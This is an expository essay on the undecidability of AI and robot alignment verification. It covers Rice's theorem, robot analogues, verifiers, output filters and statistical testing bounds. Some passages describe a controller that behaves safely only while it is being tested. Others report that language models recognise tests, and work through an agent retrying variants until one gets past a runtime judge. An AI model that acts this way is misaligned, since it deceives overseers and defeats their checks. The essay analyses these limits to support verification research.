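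The theorem requires two conditions. First, there must be a mechanical way to fix some of a program's inputs, including inputs that another program computes, without changing the class of the program's description. Second, there must be an interpreter, a program that runs any other program from its text, which preserves the class of each program it runs. For running time, the interpreter may slow each program by no more than a constant factor. Baldan and colleagues regard it as folklore that one-tape Turing machines have such an interpreter, while multi-tape machines seem not to. Whether the theorem covers running time therefore depends on the kind of machine.

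Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide membership in a set of programs that contains every program in one class and no program in another. Therefore, no algorithm can decide whether a program's running time grows no faster than n log n, or whether it sorts correctly in time proportional to n log n.

The proof uses a generalised form of Kleene's recursion theorem, by which every computable way of altering programs leaves at least one program in its original class. Suppose that an algorithm decides a set A, which contains every program in the class of a₁ and none in the class of a₀. Then replacing every program in A with a₀, and every program outside A with a₁, is computable, so some program p is in the same class as its replacement. If p is in A, it is in the class of a₀, and so it is not in A. If p is not in A, it is in the class of a₁, and so it is in A. Either case is a contradiction,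 so no algorithm decides A.

The set A may contain only some of the programs in other classes, so the theorem is stronger than Rice's even for ordinary outputs. It implies that a decidable trait shared by every program for one behaviour must also be shared by at least one program for each other behaviour. This is usually a much more demanding test than Fox's second condition.

Some descriptions fall outside the extended theorem as well. Baldan and colleagues give the example of the number of different variables that a program uses during a run. Their first condition requires some program to have no value, but this number always exists because even an endless run uses only finitely many variables. Whether a program uses at most k variables is still undecidable once k variables are enough to run any program e. This follows by reduction from the halting problem, using a program that runs e with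 those k variables and uses one more if e halts.

### False positives in every class

An over-approximation of a trait is a set that contains every program with the trait and possibly others, which are false positives. For example, an alarm over-approximates the unsafe door controllers if it flags all of them and perhaps some safe ones. If the alarm always gives an answer, it must have infinitely many false positives. If it had only finitely many, we could list them as exceptions and decide exactly which controllers are unsafe, which Rice's theorem rules out.

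The theorem of Baldan and colleagues also shows that the alarm gives false positives for every safe behaviour. Because it flags every program with some particular unsafe behaviour, it must flag at least one program with each other behaviour. A sound verifier that always halts is such an alarm if its refusals are treated as flags. A refusal alone therefore cannot rule out any behaviour by a controller, although the verifier may still accept another version with the same outputs, such as one with a guard. Similarly, a sound verifier that certifies programs as needing at least cubic time must refuse some that need exponential time.

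### What a claim about alignment must establish

Rice's theorem applies to alignment only if alignment is defined so that any two systems with the same outputs on the same inputs get the same verdict. Gumbau Mezquita meets this requirement by defining an alignment property as a set of computable functions, arguing that safety concerns what a system does, not its source code. His definition excludes the slow bus and the assistant whose hidden aim never affects an answer. An author whose definition includes speed or motives needs a separate reduction or has to show that the conditions of an extended theorem hold.

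The author must also show that some programs are aligned and others are not. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) is more careful here than many papers. Before extending a result about halting to another property, it states that the property must be semantic and non-trivial. For programs that call an AI system as they run, it adds the condition that the call must not by itself give the program the property. Otherwise, calling a harmful AI system could make a program harmful whether or not the rest of the program did any harm, and the reduction would fail.

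Finally, the claim must concern a class of systems broad enough for the reduction. Rice's theorem covers all programs in a general-purpose language, and a narrower class needs its own proof that, for every e, it contains a system whose alignment depends on whether e halts. For example, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal that a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is undecidable for Turing-complete designs. For feed-forward networks, which pass each input once through a fixed series of layers, the result shows only that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

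## Robots that run without end: an analogue of Rice's theorem

A robot's control program repeatedly reads the sensors and chooses an action, usually with no planned end. Such programs form a narrower class than the one Rice's theorem covers, so the claim that no algorithm can judge them needs its own proof. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) give one in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*. They conclude that no algorithm can always tell from a robot's program whether the robot will behave ethically or legally. The proof depends on assumptions about the robot's memory and surroundings, and it covers fewer legal and ethical rules than they suggest.

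### Why Rice's theorem does not carry over

According to Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, robot programs differ from the programs of computability theory because they interact with their surroundings, may never terminate, answer every input within a bounded time, and usually cannot be joined together to make new programs. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, found some of the same differences in computer security. The textbook Turing machine accepts or rejects a finite input, which makes it a poor model of an operating system that should run indefinitely. They therefore described a program by the endless sequences of events it can produce.

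The original proof does not work for these robots because their answering time is bounded. It constructs a program that returns nothing while another program, e, keeps running. A robot has to complete every cycle, even if its response is to do nothing, so it cannot wait for e to finish.

Rice's theorem also fails for programs that always halt. Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, worked out which properties are decidable for classes of such programs. The simplest decidable properties depend on a finite part of a program's behaviour. For example, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program returns 7 on the input 0, because the program may never halt, but if the program always halts, running it once on that input is enough.

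Other decidable properties in Hoyrup's account depend on the whole behaviour. If the programs of the class are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, one such property is that, for every n, some program numbered n or lower agrees with the given program on the first n inputs. For the usual classes, no finite amount of observation can confirm that a program has this property. But the property is decidable if the program's own number, i, is known. Program i agrees with itself, so the condition holds for every n from i upwards, and only the smaller values of n need checking. Hoyrup proves that all decidable properties of such classes are built from these two kinds.

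*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) nevertheless applies Rice's theorem directly to interactive agents. It shows that each agent corresponds to a partial computable function, which takes a task and a source of randomness and returns the history of the interaction, and that properties of interactive behaviour depend only on this function. But Rice's theorem also requires a program for every partial computable function, including those that never answer. Agents that always answer in bounded time do not meet this requirement. For example, whether a door controller opens on a "clear" reading in its first cycle is a non-trivial property of its behaviour, but running one cycle is enough to check it.

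An analogue of Rice's theorem may still hold for systems that never stop, but each kind of system needs a separate proof. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* mentions Kari's analogue for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update repeatedly according to the states of their neighbours. An automaton's limit set consists of the patterns that can still occur after any number of updates. Kari proved that every non-trivial property of limit sets is undecidable.

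### The robot model

In Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's model, a robot has a fixed number of input and output ports and a finite set of signals for each. It repeats an operating cycle forever, reading an input s and producing an output b each time. The special output nil means the robot does nothing. The pair (s, b) is an interaction, and an endless sequence of interactions (s₀, b₀)(s₁, b₁)… is an interactive run. Each cycle can execute at most a fixed number of instructions. If a program halts or jams, the robot outputs nil by default and goes on to the next cycle, so every program with correct syntax is a valid robot program.

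The door controller fits this model with small changes. It now receives one new reading each second instead of the list of all readings so far, so it has to store whatever it needs from the past. The output nil can replace SHUT, since only OPEN moves the door. A run might begin (clear, OPEN), (clear, nil), (occupied, nil).

Let L(R) be the set of all interactive runs that robot R can produce, over all the input sequences it may encounter. This set is the robot's behaviour, and two robots are equivalent if their sets are equal. For a property P, let L(P) be the set of runs that satisfy P. The robot satisfies P if L(R) ⊆ L(P), so it fails if even one possible run violates P. Alpern and Schneider (1985) used the same definition for concurrent programs in *Defining Liveness*.

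This definition judges each run separately, so it leaves out requirements that compare runs. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of information-flow policies, which depend on the whole set of a program's possible executions. A ban on discrimination can also depend on more than one run. If the law requires a lending machine to give each applicant the same answer it would have given if they were of the other sex, no one can tell from a record of one run whether the machine complied.

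The proof also uses idle robots, which output nil in every cycle. An idle robot can still compute internally, a few instructions per cycle, and can watch for a change in some condition C. The condition must be of a kind that stays false once it has turned false, such as "machine e has not halted yet". Wiedermann and van Leeuwen assume that any robot M can be combined with an idle robot in two ways:

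- **Idle, then act:** the robot outputs nil until C turns false, and then runs as a freshly started M.
- **Act, then idle:** the robot runs as M until C turns false, and then outputs nil for ever.

They also assume that an algorithm can write the combined program from M's program. Two arbitrary robots need not be combinable, since joining a vacuum cleaner's program to a drone's may make no sense. But an idle robot's body doesn't matter, so another robot can simulate it.

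### Regular properties

The theorem covers only properties that Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call regular. A regular property meets two conditions, one for each combination:

- **The delay condition:** if a run breaks P, it still breaks P after any finite period of idling is placed before it.
- **The stopping condition:** if a run that consists entirely of idling breaks P, it still breaks P after any finite period of activity is placed before it.

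"Never opens on a person" is regular. A run violates this property if the interaction (occupied, OPEN) occurs anywhere in it, and idling beforehand only delays that interaction to a later cycle. The stopping condition holds because a run of pure idling never opens the door, so it contains no violation to which the condition could apply.

The property "acts infinitely often" is also regular, where acting means giving any output other than nil. A run breaks it if the robot acts only finitely many times. Idling beforehand adds no actions, and a finite period of activity adds only finitely many, so the total remains finite.

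The property "acts at least once" is not regular. Only a run of pure idling violates it, and such a run still violates it after more idling is added, so the delay condition holds. But adding one action before the idling satisfies the property, so the stopping condition fails.

The property "acts within the first ten cycles" fails for the same reason. If the first ten outputs of a run are nil, the first ten are still nil after a delay. But putting an action in the first cycle, before a run that only idles, produces a run that satisfies the property.

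The last example shows that the theorem needs some condition of this kind, because the property is non-trivial but decidable. If the door's sensor can give its two readings in any order, there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten readings, and we can run the controller on each. Regularity is sufficient for undecidability in this model but not necessary. "Acts at least once" is not regular, but it is undecidable, because a robot that idles until machine e halts, and then acts in every cycle, has the property exactly if e halts.

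Regularity resembles what Alpern and Schneider call absolute liveness. A property is an absolute-liveness property if at least one run satisfies it and adding any finite period of activity to the start of a satisfying run gives another satisfying run. Regularity instead concerns the runs that break a property. If the runs that break P form an absolute-liveness property, P is regular. Both regular examples above meet this condition.

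Wiedermann and van Leeuwen write that being ethical and being legal are "easily seen" to be regular, but whether they are depends on the rules. A duty to respond to every alarm within ten cycles is regular, because an unanswered alarm remains unanswered whatever happened before it. A rule that the door may open only after three "clear" readings in a row fails the delay condition. A robot that opens the door in its first cycle breaks this rule, but it may comply if three idle cycles with "clear" readings come first. A duty to register once with an authority fails the stopping condition, as "acts at least once" does.

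These rules are still undecidable. The delay condition requires every violation to remain a violation after a delay, but the proof requires only one robot that can break the rule however long it has waited. For the three-readings rule, a controller that opens in every cycle is such a robot, because someone may be in the bay whenever it starts.

An earlier version of the theorem, in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour of Robots* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021), avoids the problem. It requires a program that always satisfies the property, and replacement actions that lead to violations if they take over while the robot is running. The duty to register meets these conditions, since a robot can register in its first cycle and start breaking other laws later. But one has to find such a program and such actions, whereas the later version works with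 any robot that satisfies the property and any robot that does not.

### From a hidden condition to a visible violation

Suppose P is regular and non-trivial, so some robot M satisfies it and some robot N does not. All idle robots have the same behaviour, so either all satisfy P or none do. Let C be any condition that an idle robot can watch for.

1. If idle robots satisfy P, build the robot that idles until C turns false and then runs as N. If C never turns false, all its runs are idle runs, which satisfy P. If C turns false in some run, N starts at that point. N can produce a run that breaks P, and by the delay condition that run still breaks P after the idling.
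2. If idle robots do not satisfy P, build the robot that runs as M until C turns false and then idles. If C never turns false, the robot behaves exactly like M and satisfies P. If C turns false in some run, the robot stops acting. Some idle run breaks P, and by the stopping condition it still breaks P after the activity of M.

In both cases, the new robot fails to satisfy P if and only if C becomes false in one of its runs (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, Lemma 2). Its behaviour therefore depends on an internal event that need have nothing to do with P.

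The proof of Theorem 1 uses the condition "machine e has not yet halted on its own number". The new robot runs a fixed number of steps of e in each cycle, so it keeps to its time limit. Since the robot's readings do not affect e, the condition turns false in every run or in none. The robot therefore fails to satisfy P if and only if e halts on its own number. An algorithm can write this robot's program for any e, so an algorithm that decided P would also decide which machines halt on their own number, which is impossible.

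If P is trivial, however, an algorithm that always answers yes or one that always answers no decides it. The theorem is therefore that a regular property is decidable exactly when it is trivial.

For the door, let P be "never opens on a person". An idle controller satisfies P, and a controller that outputs OPEN in every cycle does not. The combined controller runs, say, 100 steps of e each second and outputs nil until e halts. If e never halts, the door never moves, so P holds. If e halts after a million steps, the controller idles for 10,000 seconds (about two and three-quarter hours) and then opens the door every second, whether or not anyone is in the bay.

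The property "acts infinitely often" needs the other combination, because an idle robot does not have it. Let M be the controller that outputs OPEN in every cycle. The combined controller outputs OPEN in every cycle until e halts and then never acts again, so it acts infinitely often if and only if e never halts.

An earlier construction, for controllers that always answer, restarted e for each list of n readings and ran it for n steps. A robot with a fixed time limit per cycle cannot do this, because n keeps growing. It has to store e's configuration at the end of each cycle and continue from there in the next. Each cycle is then short, but the stored configuration may grow without limit, so the robot needs unlimited memory.

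Step 1 also makes the unstated assumption that the inputs that led N to break P are still possible after the delay. This may not hold, because Wiedermann and van Leeuwen allow each input to depend on the robot's surroundings and on what has happened so far. Suppose that people enter the loading bay only during the first minute after the controller is switched on. A controller that opens in every cycle is then unsafe, but one that idles for an hour first will never open on a person. Step 2 needs a similar assumption about the inputs of the idle run. An ordinary loading bay meets both assumptions, because people may enter it at any time.

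### Certifying good robots and exposing bad ones

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen remark that if P is regular and non-trivial, the set of robots that satisfy it is not even recursively enumerable. The robot built from e satisfies P exactly when e never halts, so a procedure that could confirm every robot that satisfies P could also confirm every machine that never halts, which is impossible.

Not all classical semantic properties are this hard. Whether a program returns OPEN on at least one list is undecidable, but a search through all lists eventually confirms every program that does. A search can also confirm that a robot always acts at least once, provided that every sequence of input signals is possible. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it simulates the robot on all input sequences of length n, and it answers yes once the robot has acted on every one of them. If the search never ended, there would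 be arbitrarily long input sequences on which the robot had not acted. Because there are only finitely many signals, Kőnig's lemma would then give an infinite sequence on which the robot never acts. The search therefore ends for every robot that always acts at least once. No regular, non-trivial property allows such a procedure, because the combined robots satisfy the property only if e runs for ever.

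Bad robots are easier to identify if P is a safety property and an algorithm can recognise violations of it. As with the earlier door controllers, we can then search through longer and longer sequences of inputs that the robot may encounter. This search will eventually find a violation by every bad robot, but no procedure can confirm that a robot is good in every case where it is.

For some safety properties, no algorithm can recognise every violation. Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, each violation of a safety property occurs at a specific point and cannot be repaired afterwards, but the definition does not require an algorithm that finds this point. Suppose that a robot must never announce the number of a Turing machine that runs for ever on its own number. The robot breaks this rule as soon as it announces such a number, but recognising the violation requires recognising that the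 machine never halts, so no algorithm can recognise every robot that breaks the rule.

For the property "acts infinitely often", no procedure can confirm every good robot, and none can expose every bad one. The theorem rules out confirming the good ones. A robot that idles until machine e halts and then acts in every cycle is bad exactly when e never halts. A procedure that exposed every bad robot would therefore recognise every machine that runs for ever, which is impossible. A long pause in a robot's activity is weak evidence in either direction, since the robot may resume in the next cycle or never.

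### Memory, surroundings and composition

The proof requires robots that can simulate any Turing machine for as long as it runs. In their 2021 paper, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann write that the argument "depends crucially" on unbounded memory, an assumption they consider too strong in practice. In the 2022 version, the robot can instead leave the simulation to an outside computer ("the cloud") and receive a message if e halts. Their separate theorem on the limits of verifiers that test a robot by interacting with it does not require universal processors.

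If the cloud does the computation, the robot's program can be very simple. It idles until the message arrives, then opens the door in every cycle. An inspector can see from this program that the door will open on a person if the message ever comes. The only undecidable question is whether it will come, and that depends on the cloud's computation, not on the robot. A cautious inspector can treat the message as an input that may arrive at any time and reject the robot. This inspection is sound but not complete, because it also rejects robots whose message would never arrive.

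Wiedermann and van Leeuwen note that an algorithm can determine whether L(R) is contained in L(P) if the robot and the property can both be described by finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Dixon (2020), in *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, describes a practical method of this sort called model checking, in which a program automatically checks whether a model of the system has a given property and returns a counterexample if it does not. Dixon applies it to a robot's decision-making, but not to low-level control such as movement.

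The behaviour of modern AI systems is not automatically undecidable. In *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024) argue that a language model that no longer learns is equivalent to a finite-state machine, though one with an astronomical number of states. They also describe a construction by Schuurmans in which a language model simulates a universal Turing machine by reading from and writing to an external memory. For a robot controlled by a language model, whether the theorem's assumption about computing power holds therefore depends on the memory and outside services connected to the model as well as on the model itself.

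Even in the finite case, the answer depends on which inputs the robot can encounter. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018) that formal verification of a real-world system must use a model of its environment, and that such a model is necessarily incomplete. The result is correct if the actual environment matches the model. An inspector who understands the program perfectly may still get the set L(R) wrong, because L(R) also depends on what happens around the robot.

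The assumption about composition limits the theorem to families of robots that also contain the combined robots. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen contend that all familiar classes of autonomous robots meet this condition. Their claim is plausible for robots that accept any program in a general-purpose language, but a manufacturer can choose a narrower family. Suppose that every door controller must pass its output through a guard that replaces OPEN with nil whenever the reading is "occupied". The manufacturer can still combine these controllers with idle ones and let them simulate any machine e. If e halts, the controller starts sending OPEN in every cycle, but the guard blocks the command whenever someone is in the bay. Every controller in this family is safe, so safety is a trivial property within the family and, by the theorem, decidable.

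## Testing and monitoring a running system

An inspector who cannot settle a question by reading a robot's program can switch the robot on and watch it. As with the door, watching alone can expose a violation of a ban but cannot show that a program will never commit one. Pérez-Acle studies two rules that are even harder to check. One requires a published report to read the same whichever of two secret memos the program received, and the other requires every request to get an answer eventually. Two reports that agree so far may differ later, and if one is shorter, its program may only be slow. An unanswered request may get an answer tomorrow, and an answer today does not show whether the next request will get one. Pérez-Acle proves that for these two rules no procedure can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every case of compliance.

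Besides watching a program run, a tester can choose its inputs while studying it, check each output before it takes effect, or count failures over thousands of trials.

### A robot that waits for its verdict

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen consider a verifier that has a robot's complete program and chooses the robot's inputs round by round, from those the robot could meet in operation. After a finite time, the verifier stops and answers yes or no to whether the robot has property P in all its runs. The verifier need not be an algorithm, and the robot has access to the verifier's progress. They prove (Theorem 2) that no such verifier is right about every robot if P is non-trivial and regular (the condition on idling that their analogue of Rice's theorem also uses).

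The proof uses the combined robots from that earlier theorem, which behave well until some condition turns false. Here the condition is that no verifier has yet stopped and approved the robot. For the loading-bay door, the controller works as follows:

1. While the test runs, output nil, so that the door stays shut.
2. If the verdict is "unsafe", output nil for ever.
3. If the verdict is "safe", output OPEN in every cycle.

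If the verifier returns "safe", the door will open whether or not someone is in the bay, so the verdict is wrong. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen require a verifier to give the same answer about a robot in every session, whichever test inputs it chooses. So if the verifier returns "unsafe" in one session, no session ends with "safe", the door never opens, and "unsafe" is wrong as well.

This controller has to remember only the verdict, so the theorem applies even to robots with very little memory. Extra computing power does not help the verifier. Anyone who reads the three steps can see that the controller is safe unless somebody approves it, but the verifier has to return one of two verdicts, and returning either one makes it false. A verifier that may decline to certify avoids the problem by declining here. The door then stays shut, but it would never have opened anyway.

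The proof works only if the robot can learn the verdict. If it cannot, its behaviour does not depend on the verdict, so whether it has P is settled before the test begins. A verifier "of whatever kind" could then be a complete list of the right answers, so the claim that no verifier of any kind exists would be false. By the analogue of Rice's theorem, however, no algorithm could produce that list for robots with unlimited memory.

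Hiding the verdict from the robot is difficult in practice. If the owner scraps every robot that fails, keeping a robot reveals that it passed. A controller could idle for a day after any test and then open the door in every cycle, since it would still be running only if it had passed. If the verifier is an algorithm, a robot with enough memory can also carry a copy of it and compute the verdict, as the adversarial model of Melo and colleagues does.

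A model can recognise a test more easily than it can learn the test's result, and Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that current language models sometimes do recognise tests. This weakens the evidence from testing, but it does not produce the contradiction in Theorem 2. If a model behaves well only under test, the verdict "unsafe" is correct, and a verifier that studies the program as well as testing it might reach that verdict.

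The proof also assumes that the verifier gives the same verdict in every session. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call this requirement "quite strong" but think that a reliable verifier has to meet it. Without it, the second half of the proof fails, because a verifier might return "unsafe" on Monday and, after different inputs, "safe" on Tuesday. The door would open after Tuesday's test, so Monday's "unsafe" verdict would be correct.

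The theorem still holds if "always correct" means correct in every session. Whether a robot has P in all its runs doesn't change between sessions, so a verifier that is correct in every session gives the same answer each time. The assumption matters only for verifiers that may be wrong in some sessions, such as the Monday and Tuesday verifier. The requirement is strong because any finite test, whichever inputs it uses, must yield an exact answer about endless behaviour.

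### Checking each output before release

A less ambitious method leaves the robot's future open and checks each output as it comes. Melo and colleagues describe an output filter of this kind. It uses the judge from their argument about verifiers, here called J. The filter runs the model M on an input i and passes the result to the judge. If the judge approves, the filter releases M(i). Otherwise it releases a default output d(i), which the judge is known to approve:

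F(i) = M(i) if J approves M(i) for input i, and F(i) = d(i) otherwise.

The judge approves every output of F, whatever M is, and the proof does not depend on how M works. One example is an image classifier that should give the probability that a picture shows a cat. Nothing in its training prevents it from returning 1.3, so a final step forces the number into the range from 0 to 1. The guard on the door controller works similarly, with a judge that takes the latest reading and the proposed command as inputs.

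The filter makes the system slower, and the defaults can make it less accurate. The judge cannot examine an answer that M never produces, but the filter can return the default after a time limit. Choosing the default can be harder. SHUT is always acceptable under the rule about people in the bay, but if the door also had to open during a fire, the filter would need a different default whenever the alarm was ringing.

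Arkin, Ulam and Duncan proposed such a check in 2009, before current AI models existed. Their "ethical governor" was meant to constrain lethal action by an autonomous system. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen describe governors as devices that keep robots from acting unethically while they operate, and conclude that their theorems rule out such devices. They had already reached this conclusion in their 2021 paper, which contains a separate theorem about checking robots at runtime.

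In that paper, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann study robots that send each other messages. An observer has a module that should determine whether a message obeys a rule P, such as being ethical. The module receives the sender's and receiver's programs, as well as the receiver's internal state and situation. The proof concerns exceptional situations, in which the sender's message depends only on this information about the receiver. P is non-trivial if, in at least one of these situations, one message obeys P and another breaks it, no matter which robot sends them. In their example, the receiver faces a dilemma like the trolley problem, and the observer regards "go left" as ethical and "go right" as unethical.

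Suppose that the module is always correct. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann construct a sender, A, that can also use the module. When A meets a robot B in this dilemma, it calls the module to find out whether a robot with B's program would send B an ethical message. A sends "go right" if the module returns yes and "go left" if it returns no. If B runs the same program as A, the module's answer is about A's own message, and A sends the message that makes that answer wrong.

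Therefore, no module can be right about all robots if the robots can call it. For robots with limited memory, the theorem covers modules whose time and memory use stays within a bound set by the size of their inputs, so that a robot has enough of both to run them. Without the memory limit, the theorem covers every deterministic module, even one that is not an algorithm.

The module never receives A's message. It has to work out what A will send from A's program, which starts by calling the module. A module that simulated A would have to simulate that call, and then the call inside the simulated call, without ever reaching the message. A governor runs after a message is chosen but before it is sent, so it can examine the message directly. If the module also received the message as input, the proof would fail. A rule that passes "go left" and blocks "go right" in this dilemma is correct about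 both messages, and the definition of non-triviality guarantees that it is correct whichever robot sends them. A can still consult the rule before choosing, but finding that "go right" breaks P does not force it to obey P.

The 2022 theorems do not exclude this kind of governor either. They show that nobody has a general method for telling whether a robot would behave well if left alone, but a governor, like the guard on the door controller, does not need such a method. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which derives its own limit on advance certification from the halting problem, notes that controllers that change a system's later behaviour must meet a different specification. The corollary in the 2021 paper defines an ethical governor as a means of verifying that robots' interactions are always ethical. The theorem rules out that kind of verification, but preventing a forbidden output is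 a different task.

A filter can enforce a rule even when no algorithm can always recognise violations of it. The previous section's robot, which must never announce the number of a Turing machine that runs for ever on its own number, is subject to such a rule. The filter can hold back each number, simulate the corresponding machine on that number, and release the number only if the simulation halts. It never releases a forbidden number and eventually releases every permitted one, although it may hold a permitted number for a very long time.

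### Harms that no single output reveals

A filter may approve every output and still let harm through. Suppose a purchasing agent may place orders of up to £1,000, and the filter checks each order against that limit. Five hundred orders of £900 would all pass, for a total of £450,000. Melo and colleagues acknowledge a gap of this kind. Their judge assesses a single output of a language model, so if a developer runs the model in a loop as an agent, approval of each output guarantees nothing about the agent as a whole. A judge that kept a running total would stop the purchases, but only if somebody had thought to include the total in the rule.

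Remembering a run is not enough to enforce rules that compare different possible runs, such as Pérez-Acle's rule about the secret memos. If a program publishes 0 after one memo and 1 after the other, neither digit alone reveals the leak. A monitor could run a second copy of the program on the other memo and release an item only when both copies have produced it. But if the second copy produces nothing for a while, the monitor cannot tell whether that copy is slow or will never produce anything more. If the monitor stops waiting at a deadline, it will sometimes block an item that would have been the same in both runs.

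Other rules are hard to write down. Melo and colleagues regard defining the judge as the main difficulty in applying their filter. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no formal target for alignment exists, and that further research will not supply one because human values and intentions resist complete formalisation. The claim about further research is a conjecture about values and does not follow from any theorem about verification. People agree on a written rule for many narrower tasks. But where no such rule exists, developers have to use an approximate judge, often another AI model, and the filter then guarantees only that this judge approved each output.

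An approximate judge will sometimes block safe actions and sometimes allow unsafe ones, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) examines gates that check the actions of tool-using AI agents at runtime. It concludes that the gates in its experiments achieved safety by overblocking, and one stopped 78% of the agent's calls. It also reports attacks that the gate itself created. It recommends that developers disclose whether an agent can see when its calls are blocked, since this can change what the agent does next.

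A visible refusal gives the agent information, much as the verdict did in Theorem 2. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 1% of the variants of some harmful action, independently of one another, and the agent tries a new variant after each refusal. The chance that the judge blocks all of the first 300 variants is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the agent has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

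### What a run of clean tests shows

The same arithmetic gives a limit on a system's failure rate when testers have seen no failures. Suppose that each test has the same probability p of failure and that the tests are independent. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which a clean record would be a 5% coincidence, set this chance to 0.05 and take logarithms:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

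When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than this, n tests without failure would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/n an upper bound at 95% confidence. This means that the method gives a bound that is too low at most 5% of the time, not that this particular system has a 95% probability of being within the bound.

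After 3,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in a thousand. If a system takes a million actions a day and each test is equivalent to one action, that bound allows about a thousand failures a day. Lowering it to one failure a day would take three million tests with no failures. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 3,000, or nearly 1,600 failures a day.

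*CORE-RL* (2026) tests control policies that a machine has learned by trial and error. It uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method that also works when some tests fail. When none fail, the interval's one-sided form gives the bound derived above. The paper warns against the more familiar normal approximation, which becomes unreliable when the failure rate is close to zero. After 3,000 tests without a failure, that approximation gives a failure rate of zero with a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies that the tests proved the system perfect.

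This kind of testing requires no knowledge of the program, so it works whether or not an algorithm could decide the property in question. The result does depend on how the testers chose the tests. *CORE-RL* draws a new initial state and new random disturbances for each trial, because the method requires independent trials with the same chance of failure. If 3,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios with 30 near-copies of each, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, for which the bound is about 3%.

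The testers must also recognise a failure when it happens. If they notice only half of all failures, a clean record puts an upper bound of 3/n on the rate of noticed failures and about 6/n on the true rate. According to Agarwal, nobody can calculate this correction with confidence for alignment, because all current evaluations score systems against substitutes for the real objective, and the size of the gap between the substitutes and the objective is known only from experiments.

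### When conditions change

A bound on the failure rate from testing applies only to the conditions of the tests. Suppose a system fails on every request of a certain kind and on no others, and this kind makes up one in 10,000 of the test inputs. The chance that 3,000 random tests include no such request is about 74%. If one in ten requests from users is of this kind, a system that handles a million requests a day will fail about 100,000 times daily. The bound of one in a thousand was correct for the mix of requests in the tests, but users are sending a different mix.

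*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that no method that sees only outputs can accurately estimate the risk in operation unless the number of tests multiplied by the share of tests in the critical condition is large. This holds even if the tester chooses each input based on earlier answers. The paper notes that such cases can arise without any deception, when actual users differ from those the testers had in mind. It also shows that, in its model, access to a system's internals can avoid the limit.

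The controller that waits for its verdict is an extreme case. It passes any number of tests because the door never moves during a test. The 3/n bound on its behaviour under test is accurate, but it no longer applies once somebody approves the controller.

Changes to the system have the same effect as changes in its surroundings. Tests of the old version do not count towards n for the new one without a further argument that the update leaves the failure rate unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita argues that statistical testing therefore does little to get around the limits on certifying systems that keep modifying themselves. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes statistical certification for AI regulation and demonstrates it on automatic emergency braking, but leaves certification after successive software updates to future work.

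Records from operation can partly make up for these weaknesses, because they come from real users and the current version of the system. A day of a million independent actions without a failure lowers the bound to three in a million for that day's conditions. Developers can use such figures in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This evidence suits failures that people can notice and recover from. It cannot justify the first day of operation, and it is little use for a failure that must not happen even once.

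### Exact certificates from samples

Testing can limit how often a system fails without showing that it never fails. Agarwal proves that no finite number of queries can provide a sound and complete certificate over an unlimited range of inputs. Suppose a verifier certifies a well-behaved system after checking its outputs on n inputs. Another system can give the same outputs on those inputs and misbehave on some other input. The verifier cannot distinguish the two systems, so it certifies both and is not sound. If it rejects both, it is not complete, because it has rejected a well-behaved system.

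Agarwal also calculates, for a simple example, how the gap shrinks with more testing. In the least favourable case, a sound and deterministic verifier that makes n queries has a miss rate of at least 1/(2(n + 1)). The miss rate is roughly the share of the input range that the verifier leaves uncovered, which is different from the failure rate in the 3/n bound. Doubling the number of tests roughly halves both bounds, but no finite number of tests brings either to zero.

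Knowing that a system belongs to a narrow class does not always make it easier to test. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) examines how many examples a tester needs to confirm that a learned system computes exactly the intended function. For some classes of circuits, one gate more than necessary makes this number grow exponentially with the length of the input. Accepting a small error rate makes the task easier but can leave many errors. A 100-bit input has about 10³⁰ possible values, so an error rate of one in a thousand would mean wrong answers for about 10²⁷ of them.

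Agarwal's proof assumes that the verifier sees only outputs. A verifier that can read the program may need no tests at all, as with the guarded door controller. Agarwal's experiment shows something similar for a neural network with 32 hidden units. Agarwal trained the network to return at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region of inputs, then applied a sound method that uses the network's weights to calculate a lower limit on its output over a whole area. The method certified areas covering up to 49% of the region, each containing infinitely many inputs if inputs are treated as real numbers, but was inconclusive for the larger areas tested. On the full region, the lower limit was only 0.0002. Agarwal presents the failure to certify the full region as an instance of the theorem, but the network classified only 95% of the points on a test grid correctly. Some of its errors may lie inside the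 region, in which case no sound method could certify it.

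## Finite computers and bounded running time

The undecidability proofs in the earlier sections assume unlimited memory or inputs of unlimited length, and no real computer has either. A common and correct reply is that nothing about a real machine is therefore undecidable. However, an algorithm guaranteed to reach an answer may take far too long to be useful.

### A finite machine must halt or repeat

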